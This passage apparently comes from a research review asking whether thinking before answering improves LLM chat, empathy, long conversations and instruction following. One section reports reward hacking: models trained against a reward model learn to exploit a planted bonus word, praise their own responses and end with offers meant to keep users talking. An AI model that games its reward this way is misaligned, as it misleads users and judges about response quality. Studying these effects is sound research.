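Wu and colleagues sorted new requests into 20 categories of 200 each to see where thinking helped, and had GPT-4 compare the thinking model's responses with the control's. The thinking model made large gains in language and translation, marketing, health, research, and mathematics. On the AlpacaEval requests, it also did much better on music and art, entertainment, and cooking.

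These gains are evidence that thinking helps with more than mathematics and logic. They don't show which kinds of request benefit most, because the ranking of the categories changed a great deal when the researchers used another judge or the other thinking instruction. Mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation were among the few categories that improved consistently.

The gain in mathematics is doubtful because it rests on a judge model's preferences. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, the original model got 79.2% right when it answered directly. After training on UltraFeedback, the thinking models got 78.5% right with the general instruction and 70.6% with the specific one.

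Another version of the test told the models to give only the final number. A thinking model trained on the synthetic requests got only 21.4% right, compared with 51.3% for its control, even though it could work out the answer in its thoughts first. It had probably learned to use its thoughts for something other than calculation. General thoughts also shrank from 815 characters to 314 over four rounds of training on UltraFeedback. Only 2.2% of those training requests were mathematical, so they gave the models little practice at arithmetic.

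Thinking can also make a response more elaborate without improving it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which breed of dog is smallest. The model's draft names the Chihuahua and gives its height as 15 to 23 cm. The model then writes that the draft needs interesting facts. The final response adds that exceptional specimens reach "a mere" 25 cm, which is taller than the range in the draft.

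### Reinforcement learning with traces

Bhaskar and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). Like TPO, it rewards only the response. The two differ mainly in their training algorithm. TPO collects thousands of outputs and then trains on pairs of them, whereas the main version of RLMT uses GRPO, which samples new outputs at every step.

Most runs began with the warm start on about 6,000 examples from Gemini. The models then made one pass over the roughly 7,500 real user requests, writing eight responses to each. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the responses. The researchers also trained two base models without a warm start, using only a prompt that described the format. Each thinking model had a matching model that answered without thinking first.

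Each cell below gives the direct twin's score, then the thinking twin's. PopQA is a set of factual questions about people and things, many of them obscure. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | PopQA | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 / 38.1 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 16.3 / 15.9 | 84.2 / 80.9 | 24.5 / 30.3 | 17.7 / 15.6 | 61.2 / 61.7 |
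| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 / 31.0 | 51.0 / 54.0 | 13.1 / 19.1 | 60.9 / 65.7 | 24.4 / 22.8 | 19.7 / 21.8 | 72.8 / 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.0 / 50.4 | 45.6 / 58.7 | 19.9 / 22.9 | 83.6 / 84.3 | 31.8 / 34.0 | 21.1 / 22.1 | 71.7 / 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.4 / 46.3 | 41.6 / 50.5 | 16.3 / 20.8 | 72.6 / 75.6 | 21.9 / 22.5 | 17.0 / 20.1 | 73.1 / 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −4.8 / 7.2 | 29.8 / 34.0 | 4.5 / 5.6 | 47.5 / 49.0 | 29.5 / 31.2 | 16.0 / 18.0 | 55.2 / 56.2 |
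| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | 13.4 / 22.2 | 48.4 / 54.0 | 8.8 / 10.8 | 50.7 / 54.0 | 25.2 / 24.2 | 16.0 / 18.0 | 71.9 / 71.8 |

In all six pairs, the thinking model scored 2 to 13 points higher than its non-thinking counterpart on both WildBench and AlpacaEval 2. It usually did better at creative writing as well, but the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.3 points lower with thinking, and slightly lower on Arena-Hard v2 and IFBench. Thinking didn't consistently improve knowledge. On MMLU-Redux, the thinking model scored lower in four of the six pairs, including by 5.5 points for the warm-started Qwen2.5-7B.

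Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in chat, with or without thinking. After its warm start, the direct version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 18.5 on the three chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised that to 35.8, and the thinking version reached 44.0. The paper emphasises that this 8-billion-parameter thinking model outscores Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on chat and creative writing. The direct version does too, averaging 47.8 on the same four benchmarks, compared with 32.1 for the larger Llama model and 45.2 for the Qwen model.

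The training algorithm also seems to explain most of RLMT's advantage over TPO. Bhaskar and colleagues applied both methods to the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 27.0 on the chat benchmarks after TPO and 35.4 after RLMT. Its counterpart trained with GRPO but without thoughts scored 32.1.

The two models had equal training, but the thinking model uses more computation for each response because it first writes a trace of about 260 tokens. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair test of chain of thought would give both sides the same computation. In chat, for example, the direct model could write two responses and a reward model could pick the better one. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues made this comparison. Their results show that thinking improves responses, but don't show that it is the best use of the extra tokens.

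### Does the gain come from imitation or reinforcement learning?

In the warm-started pairs, the thinking model was already ahead of the direct model before reinforcement learning began. Bhaskar and colleagues trained every pair with each of three algorithms, and the next table shows how that lead changed. Each figure is the thinking model's average on the three chat benchmarks minus the direct model's.

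| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After DPO | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −0.3 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | −1.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

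The thinking model did better in 17 of the 18 pairs and tied in the other. Chance could partly explain any one of these leads, but it is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

For both warm-started base models, the thinking version's lead over the direct version shrank during reinforcement learning with every algorithm, though only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. The lead therefore seems to come from the warm start, when the thinking version imitated Gemini's plans as well as its responses. Reinforcement learning then improved both versions by similar amounts. With GRPO, the direct Llama gained 25.0 points and the thinking Llama gained 23.9.

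By contrast, the instruct models' lead grew with every algorithm, and most of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's final lead appeared during reinforcement learning. The models with no warm start are stronger evidence that this training can teach useful thinking, because they were given no plans to imitate. At first they did slightly worse when prompted to think, but they finished 2.6 to 6.1 points ahead of their counterparts trained to answer directly.

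One possible explanation is that a base model still responds poorly after 6,000 examples, so even a plan from Gemini helps it include the right things. During reinforcement learning, the direct twin could learn to include them without a plan. An instruct model already includes roughly the right things, so it has less to gain from Gemini's plans and more from learning to write plans that suit it. Nobody has tested this explanation. The base and instruct models also trained at different learning rates with PPO and GRPO, which could have affected the result.

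The shrinking lead in base models may also depend on the reward model. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B pair with two other reward models, the lead grew from 4.4 to about 6 points with each. When they kept the original reward model but took the warm-start examples from GPT-4.1-mini, the lead shrank again, from 5.4 to 3.5 points.

### Which parts of the recipe matter?

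Bhaskar and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B with a warm start, and found that the choice of training requests made a large difference. The thinking model averaged 35.4 on the chat benchmarks after training on real user requests, 32.2 after training on the simpler requests in UltraFeedback, and 25.5 after training on a random sample from a broad collection that contains many math problems and attempts to get around safety rules. The researchers conclude that harder and more conversational requests work best. But they didn't use the last two sets to train an otherwise identical model that answers without thinking, so the better requests might help such a model just as much.

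Increasing the number of requests from about 2,000 to the full set raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 44.1 to 52.3. Its WildBench score barely changed, rising from 37.7 to 38.1.

A better reward model improved chat further but lowered knowledge scores. With a newer version of Skywork, the thinking model's chat average rose from 35.4 to 39.0. With ArmoRM it was only 14.8, yet ArmoRM was the judge that worked best for Wu and colleagues, so a reward model's value seems to depend on the rest of the method. On MMLU-Redux, the thinking model's score fell from 61.1 after the warm start to 47.7 with the newer Skywork, while the direct twin's fell from 59.7 to 55.6. The paper's conclusion that a strong reward model can maintain other skills while improving chat is therefore wrong for MMLU-Redux.

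The researchers then changed the length of the trace without retraining the model. Cutting it off at 127 tokens lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the matching model that never thinks before answering. An unfinished plan was apparently worse than no plan, although the model had not been trained to work from a short one. Telling the model to re-analyse its plan if it had written fewer than 513 tokens raised the average to 37.5. Most of this gain came from WildBench, where the score rose 4.6 points, compared with 1.3 on Arena-Hard v2 and 0.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

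Bhaskar and colleagues also tried rewarding the thinking directly by having the reward model score the trace and the response together, but the average across all seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They attribute the drop to the reward model being poorly calibrated for judging traces. It was trained on people's preferences between finished responses, and a useful trace may look nothing like a finished response.

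Rewarding thoughts may be more practical in a narrower field. *MIThinker* (2026) describes a model that thinks before each turn of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The reward for a thought depends on whether it has the required structure, how it compares with a reference thought, and how a reward model trained to judge reasoning scores it. The reference thought covers the counselling strategy and the client's state of mind, and most chat requests don't come with a reference like this.

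### What do the models write in their traces?

Bhaskar and colleagues think the traces help because a model can plan a response's structure, balance competing requirements and avoid common faults before it writes the response. To see what reinforcement learning changed, they compared the traces of their best model, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with those it wrote after only the warm start. GPT-4.1-mini described the planning in each trace, identified differences that recurred across batches of requests, and judged which model showed each trait more strongly on all 1,024 WildBench tasks.

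After the warm start, the model tended to plan linearly, laying out sections and subsections and then working from a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it more often began by listing the user's constraints and the relevant subtopics. It grouped related ideas into themes before planning the details, and it went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. When asked for a thread of tweets, for example, it listed the user's requirements, planned the order of the tweets, checked the plan against the list and noted changes before writing the thread.

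The analysis shows only that these sensible habits became more common as the scores rose. The same language model both proposed the traits and judged how often they appeared. The test that cut traces short is better evidence that responses depend on the plan, but it doesn't show which part of the plan matters. Researchers could test this by, for example, deleting the list of constraints from a trace and having the model respond from what remains.

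The length of the thinking is not a reliable sign of its quality. Traces grew longer as Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without a warm start, but became shorter in TPO. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on moral arguments, using the models' own judgements as the reward. One version came to think less and write longer answers, while another lengthened both. In the version that thought less, each additional 100 words of thinking was associated with 1.48 times the odds of accepting the user's framing of a situation. The other version and the untrained model showed no clear link.

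### Do thinking models exploit the reward more?

A reward model can have weaknesses, and a model that plans might find them sooner. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues planted a weakness by adding a large bonus, half a standard deviation of the reward, to any response containing the word "absolutely". They then trained the Llama-3.1-8B twins for 100 steps. The table shows how many of the twins' responses contained the word.

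| Training step | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model started earning the bonus about 30 steps earlier, but both models ended up using the word almost every time. Each model was trained only once, so the thinking model may have produced the word sooner by chance.

The researchers also checked the ordinary GRPO runs for common ways of getting higher scores from a reward model. The figures below are changes between the warm start and the end of training, averaged over the AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench requests.

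| Feature of the response | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Ends with an offer meant to keep the user talking | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Praises itself, for example as "comprehensive" | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The direct model relied more on bullet points, and the thinking model more on self-praise and offers to continue. Both models' responses grew longer by about the same amount. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* also found that training with a reward model made responses keep getting longer, whereas its own reward, based on reference responses, made them lengthen early and then shorten.

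A judge model may also give more credit to a response that calls itself thorough. If so, some of the thinking twin's lead on the chat benchmarks comes from self-praise. Self-praise probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since the thinking twin also won a small blind comparison by human readers. Researchers could measure the effect by removing the self-praise and closing offers from both twins' responses and having the judge compare them again.

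### Do the gains hold up in later work?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, repeated part of the experiment. They used the warm-start examples and chat requests from Bhaskar and colleagues to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without thinking. They were studying reward models, so they tried many versions of the reward. The thinking model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench in all 17 of their comparisons. On Arena-Hard v2, the differences were small, and the model without thinking scored higher in three comparisons.

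Their results are less clear on whether reinforcement learning makes thinking more useful, because the effect varied with the reward. The lead from thinking on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.7 points after the warm start. It fell to 3.1 after training with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, but grew to 6.5 with the reward that gave the highest score. For that reward, a language model compares each response with several fixed ones, and the response earns a point for each win. In the original experiment, the lead for the same starting model grew from 1.0 to 13.1 points.

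The direct models in all these experiments may also do some thinking. Wu and colleagues note that their control could still reason within its response, because Meta had already trained it to do so for some requests. Further training can make a model do this more. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, Qwen3-8B wrote more like its thinking mode even with that mode off. One possible cause is that on hard questions, where only one of five attempts succeeded, the correct response was often the one that most resembled thinking, and GRPO reinforces such rare successes most strongly. If something similar happens in chat, the comparisons measure the benefit of a separate, hidden plan and understate the benefit of thinking as a whole.

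It is also unclear whether larger models benefit more or less from thinking. Bhaskar and colleagues did not have the hardware to train models of 12 billion parameters or more, and Wu and colleagues also stopped at 8 billion. Developers do use this kind of training at larger sizes. For example, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes training a thinking model with PPO and a reward model built from ranked responses, alongside training with verifiable rewards. But measuring what thinking adds at that size would require a second model trained in the same way without thinking. A larger model might gain less because it can already organise a good response without thinking first, or it might gain more because it writes better plans.

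## Does switching thinking on improve personal and longer conversations?

The experiments in the last section required training models to think about chat requests. When a model has a built-in thinking mode, researchers can run a simpler test by turning it on and off. In tests of this kind from 2026, thinking helped models keep track of long conversations but rarely made their responses warmer or more tactful.

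Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids most of the problems of comparing two models, because size, age and training stay the same. But it can't show whether reasoning training improved the model's chat, since both modes use the parameters that this training produced. If mathematics training made a model's tone colder, both modes would probably sound cold and the comparison would show no difference. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports mostly higher scores on a collection of multi-turn benchmarks with thinking on, but Gemma-4-31B generated 3.7 times as much text and Qwen-3.6-27B 5.5 times as much.

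### A withdrawn claim about emotional support

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 49 models on emotional support. GPT-5.5 played a person in distress for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversation from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether the tested model held back advice when the user only wanted to be heard. In one scenario, a widower says he has talked to nobody for two days and doesn't want anyone to fix it, so a reply that lists local clubs would score badly on that quality.

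The researchers first concluded that reasoning hurts, because three reasoning models scored about 2 points below chat models from the same developers.

| Reasoning model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are older than the chat models beside them, and newer models do much better on this test. Among Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters, scores rose by 3.07 points from the oldest model to the newest, so age alone could produce a gap of 2 points. GPT-5.4 also has a thinking mode, so the first pair doesn't compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. In another version of the analysis, the result depended on the date of the chat models. The early reasoning model o1 scored 0.85 points above chat models from 2024, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.81 points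 below those from 2026.

To remove these differences, the researchers switched thinking on and off in 11 models, using 24 to 27 matched scenarios for each. Five models did better with thinking and six did worse. Three of the improvements were statistically significant (0.33 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.51 for Qwen3.5-27B), but none of the declines was. The average change was +0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. This rules out a general loss of 2 points, and the researchers withdrew their claim.

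Switching thinking on probably helps some of the models, although the paper's description of the result as null is fair for the average. If thinking had no effect on any model, 11 comparisons would be unlikely to produce even one significant improvement.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with the study's GPT-5 result. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 2.44 points lower on holding back advice than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. But GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points when the system prompt told it to listen and not to advise unless asked, and its successor, GPT-5.4, scored 1.71 points higher than GPT-5 without that instruction. The researchers suspect that RLHF taught GPT-5 to solve problems when it should listen, but they haven't tested this.

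Judge models score the test, and their scores correlated only moderately (about 0.40) with people's own ratings on a set of real support conversations. Still, the large effect of the instruction shows that the test can detect a change in this behaviour.

### Does knowing what a user wants improve the response?

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's understanding of a user separately from the quality of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro played users, each with a persona, a mood and a goal, in conversations of up to ten turns. At each turn, the tested model first picked labels for the user's stated intent, hidden intent and emotion from fixed lists. It then wrote its response from a separate prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the responses and decided whether the user had reached the goal.

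Some personas were profiles that listed facts such as age and occupation, and others were paragraphs drawn from long conversations between real users and assistants. The researchers tested 17 models with 100 conversations for each kind of persona, but only two, from Google's Gemma-4 family, ran with thinking both off and on. Each cell gives the score with thinking off, then on.

| Measure | 31B, profiles | 26B, profiles | 31B, paragraphs | 26B, paragraphs |
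|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent correct (%) | 33.5 / 41.9 | 28.2 / 48.5 | 30.4 / 77.0 | 27.8 / 77.5 |
| Emotion correct (%) | 33.7 / 33.2 | 29.9 / 39.3 | 13.8 / 71.6 | 14.1 / 72.8 |
| Empathy (0 to 100) | 72.3 / 72.2 | 73.5 / 71.5 | 69.5 / 68.7 | 66.7 / 70.5 |
| Human-like conversation (0 to 100) | 87.9 / 88.3 | 89.3 / 90.6 | 88.7 / 86.6 | 87.1 / 89.1 |
| User reached the goal (%) | 99 / 98 | 95 / 96 | 85 / 90 | 73 / 76 |

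With the paragraph personas, thinking more than doubled the models' accuracy on hidden intents and increased their accuracy on emotions about fivefold. Empathy scores changed by less than 4 points and fell in three of the four comparisons. The paper reports that perceived quality scores changed by at most 0.10 on the original five-point scale (2 points here), but the largest change in its table is almost twice that.

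The gains in accuracy are surprisingly uniform. The lists contain 12 stated intents, 8 hidden intents and 15 emotions, yet accuracy with thinking on was between 72% and 78% for all three. Gong and colleagues suggest that thinking helped less with the profiles because they already reveal the hidden intent. If so, accuracy with thinking off should have been higher for the profiles, but it was about the same for both kinds of persona. Thinking may instead have helped the models infer how the simulator tended to assign labels, which would be less useful with real people.

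A model that gets better at understanding users may not give them better responses. It can work out a hidden intent when a prompt asks for it and still write much the same response as before. Across the 17 models, accuracy at identifying hidden intents was a poor predictor of whether users reached their goals. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite identified only 8% of hidden intents with the paragraph personas, but its users reached their goal in 89% of conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 80%, and its users succeeded in 78%.

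The judge may also have missed small improvements in empathy. With the profiles, 16 of the 17 models scored between 63 and 78, although they range from small open models to leading commercial ones.

### Spiritual counsel and moral judgement

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests whether assistants are good spiritual company for a Muslim user. Its 140 scenarios are ordinary dilemmas. In one, the user wants help writing a message to expose a colleague who takes credit for their work. After the assistant's first response, the user applies one of six kinds of pressure, such as claiming that an assistant who cared would help. Two judge models then rate the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent), using religious texts chosen for each scenario.

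The researchers turned thinking on for three models and repeated all 840 combinations of scenario and pressure. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from −0.34 to −0.30 and GLM-5.1's from −0.18 to −0.17, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.23 to 0.20. These changes are well within the margin of error. Thinking also did not change how well the models held their position under pressure.

Other changes had much larger effects. When the user mentioned being a practising Muslim, the same three models improved by 0.43 to 0.60. A one-page guide to good counsel raised their scores further, to between 0.57 and 0.84.

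The thinking test is also limited because the researchers ran it only with the version in which the user doesn't state a religion. Since 98 of the 140 dilemmas could happen to anyone, the model couldn't work out the user's religion in those cases by thinking. A more informative test would turn thinking on after giving the model the guide, so that it could reason about how to apply it. The scores also reflect a religious standard rather than tact in general. GPT-5.5 received the lowest rating for writing a firm message cutting off contact with a critical mother, which many other people would consider good help.

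Moral judgements changed little as well. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models' verdicts on 100 dilemmas with thinking at a low setting and at the lowest setting available. Thinking changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. It more often changed the ethical framework the model gave for its verdict, in 9% to 19% of cases.

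Results from *RLVER* (2025) suggest that thinking can affect warmth in other circumstances. The paper describes models trained with rewards based on a simulated user's emotions. The model that thought first improved mainly in its insight into the user's problem and the depth of its empathy, while the model that responded without thinking improved mainly in offering practical solutions. This compares two trained models, so it doesn't show the effect of switching thinking on in a single model, but it fits the evidence that thinking helps more when training rewards its effect on the response.

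In an experiment, *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that a chatbot seemed more empathetic to participants when it displayed emotionally supportive thinking (scoring 55.6) than when it displayed no thinking (45.8). Judge models that read only the final response would miss this effect.

### Conversations of many turns

The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from much longer conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 Chinese tasks with 12 to 76 turns, based on common failures of a real chatbot. In one task, a user complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A good response must leave out lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

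Five models ran with thinking off and on: Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, two versions of Moonshot's Kimi, and two versions of Hy3 from Tencent, where some of the researchers work. All five scored higher with thinking on, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. The table gives their average scores for each type of task, calculated from the paper's results, and the smallest and largest changes among the five models.

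| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail from early on | 31.0 | 49.1 | +13.1 to +21.0 |
| Follow many accumulated instructions | 64.4 | 77.5 | +3.2 to +22.0 |
| Use the latest version of revised facts | 60.4 | 63.5 | −9.4 to +10.3 |
| Find the items that meet several conditions | 58.2 | 78.7 | +17.6 to +23.5 |
| Work out what a distant "it" refers to | 38.9 | 46.2 | +3.6 to +12.5 |
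| Wait until the conditions for acting are met | 54.3 | 55.2 | −1.4 to +2.6 |

Thinking helped most when the model had to find or combine details scattered through the conversation. It barely helped when the model had to hold off on acting until certain conditions were met. In one such task, the user sets out the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, later reports some worrying signs that don't meet any of them, and asks for a quarantine plan. The model should record what is still pending and withhold the plan. Thinking also made little difference when the model had to hold back advice from a grieving person, which similarly requires not doing something that looks helpful.

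The models were still unreliable with thinking on. They met every requirement in 14% to 26% of responses, up from 12% to 20% with thinking off. One model, Kimi K2.5, got worse at using the latest version of facts that had been revised. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult and that distinguished well between models.

Thinking doesn't always help models understand a user's intent either. *PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen-3.5 on persuasion dialogues. Thinking raised accuracy on emotions from 35.75% to 41.25% in the 35-billion-parameter model and from 41.0% to 48.75% in the 397-billion one. But it lowered accuracy on intents in all three models, with the largest drop, from 73.75% to 66.5%, in the 35-billion one.

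The paper's explanation is that thinking helps with subtle cues but interferes when the text is explicit. That doesn't fit the Gemma-4 results, where accuracy on stated intents rose as much as accuracy on hidden ones. There is better evidence that thinking helps models remember long conversations than that it generally helps them understand people.

### When "off" still includes some thinking

All these comparisons depend on a model thinking in one mode and not in the other, but some providers don't let users turn thinking off completely. Madur notes that the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, so the comparison for that model is between minimal and low thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't offer even the minimal setting.

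The "on" setting varies even more. In Madur's test, the average number of reasoning tokens per response ranged from 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.5 at 84, Gemini 3 Flash at 532 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 912. Finding no effect in a model that writes only 33 tokens of reasoning is weak evidence about what longer thinking would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models in the test of spiritual counsel, though it may have thought for longer there.

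A model can also reason in its response when thinking is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for visible steps of reasoning before the final answer in six models at their lowest thinking setting. These steps appeared in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and almost all responses to mathematics problems without answer options. Telling the models to answer without any reasoning reduced the share for those mathematics problems to 62%, but accuracy on them fell by about 15 points.

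Lei and colleagues did not test chat, but a model can also reason in its response to a request for advice, so it might still weigh the user's options with thinking off.

### How training can move the non-thinking mode towards thinking

Reinforcement learning can make the difference between thinking on and off even less clear, as *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* shows for mathematics. In the Qwen3 models that the paper covers, the software turns thinking off by adding an empty thinking block to the end of the prompt, so the model continues as though it had already finished thinking.

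The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO, always with thinking off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% with thinking on, so the training could have taught it new skills or led it to make greater use of the thinking it could already do.

To measure how much a response $y$ resembled thinking, they asked which mode of the original model would have been more likely to write it:

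$$\mathrm{LLR}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_0(y_t\mid p_{\mathrm{on}},\,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid p_{\mathrm{off}},\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The prompts $p_{\mathrm{on}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{off}}$ have thinking on and off, respectively. A higher score means the response looks more like thinking. The "think win rate" is how often a response scores higher than one the original model wrote with thinking off, so it starts at 50%.

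A second measure uses the model's hidden states. The researchers gave the original model the same text in both modes and called the average difference in its hidden states $\mathbf{v}$. They then measured how far training had moved the hidden states with thinking off, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and calculated how much of that movement was in the direction of $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\alpha=\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^{2}}$$

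A value of 0 means no movement towards thinking, and 1 means as much movement as turning thinking on would cause. The table shows each measure before and after training, both with thinking off.

| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflective phrases such as "wait" per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
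| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Movement towards thinking, $\alpha$ | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

These measures show that the two modes became more alike, but not that this caused the gain in accuracy. To test that, the researchers generated text with the trained 8-billion-parameter model and ran the original model on the same tokens. At each layer, they replaced the trained model's hidden states with the original's along only eight directions, chosen to capture the difference between the modes. This lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of the gain over the original model's 18.9%. Replacing the eight directions along which the hidden states varied most removed 22% of the gain. The reverse swap, from the trained model into the original, gave the original model half of the gain without any training.

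The researchers also exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change it made to the model's parameters. When they tripled this change, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had never opened one. The original model never wrote this marker with thinking off. The highest accuracy at any multiple they tried was 72%, just below the original model's 74% with thinking on.

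A small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens, seem to control the switch. When the researchers kept the empty block hidden from the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the 8-billion-parameter model's next-token predictions moved 72% of the way towards thinking mode. Hiding it from the same number of randomly chosen heads moved them 3%. Training seems to act through the same heads, since copying one head's output from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the movement in hidden states.

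The reward has no explicit term for thinking, so the researchers also checked whether training on it moves the model towards thinking. A single GRPO update moved the 8-billion-parameter model slightly in that direction. When they shuffled the scores among responses to the same problem, the shift reversed, so the effect depends on which responses the update rewards.

If a developer trains the non-thinking mode in this way, comparing the two modes will understate how much thinking contributes. Nobody has shown that this happens in chat, and all three models are small and from one family. Leakage makes the modes more alike, so it can't explain the large gains in long conversations. It could hide a gain in warmth, but it probably isn't the main reason Gemma-4's empathy scores changed so little, because turning thinking on greatly improved that model's ability to name what users wanted.

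## Why do reasoning models sometimes break simple instructions?

Thinking helped models follow the many instructions that build up in long conversations, but it can lead a model to break a simple one, such as a ban on commas. In 2025, two research groups concluded that models get worse at following instructions as they get better at reasoning. Later tests suggest that thinking helps with some instructions and hurts with others, and that further training can recover much of the lost performance.

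### Telling a model to think first

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on IFEval and ComplexBench, with and without a prompt to think step by step before answering. ComplexBench has 1,150 requests whose instructions depend on one another. For example, an instruction may apply only if a condition holds. The table shows the percentage of instructions that some of the models followed.

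| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, thinking | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

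Mixtral was the only model to improve on IFEval, and every model did worse on ComplexBench. But most of these are ordinary chat models that weren't specially trained to think before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has a built-in thinking mode. With that mode on, it scored 90.2 on IFEval and 69.0 on ComplexBench, less than a point below its scores when answering directly.

Some of the losses may come from the scoring. In one example, the user asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one, but the researchers counted it as a failure because the thinking text contained commas. Their IFEval score for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which always writes a long trace, is also suspiciously low. They report 30.9 without the thinking prompt, while *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6. The two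 papers' scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes no trace, are much closer, at 63.6 and 80.6.

### Which instructions suffer?

Li and colleagues read through the IFEval responses and over 1,000 from ComplexBench, and found four common patterns:

- Thinking helps with format, such as writing valid JSON or putting the response in quotation marks.
- It helps with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times or leaving out the final full stop.
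- It hurts when the model concentrates on the content and neglects a simple rule, such as a word limit.
- It hurts when the model adds something meant to be helpful, such as an English translation in a response that should be entirely in another language.

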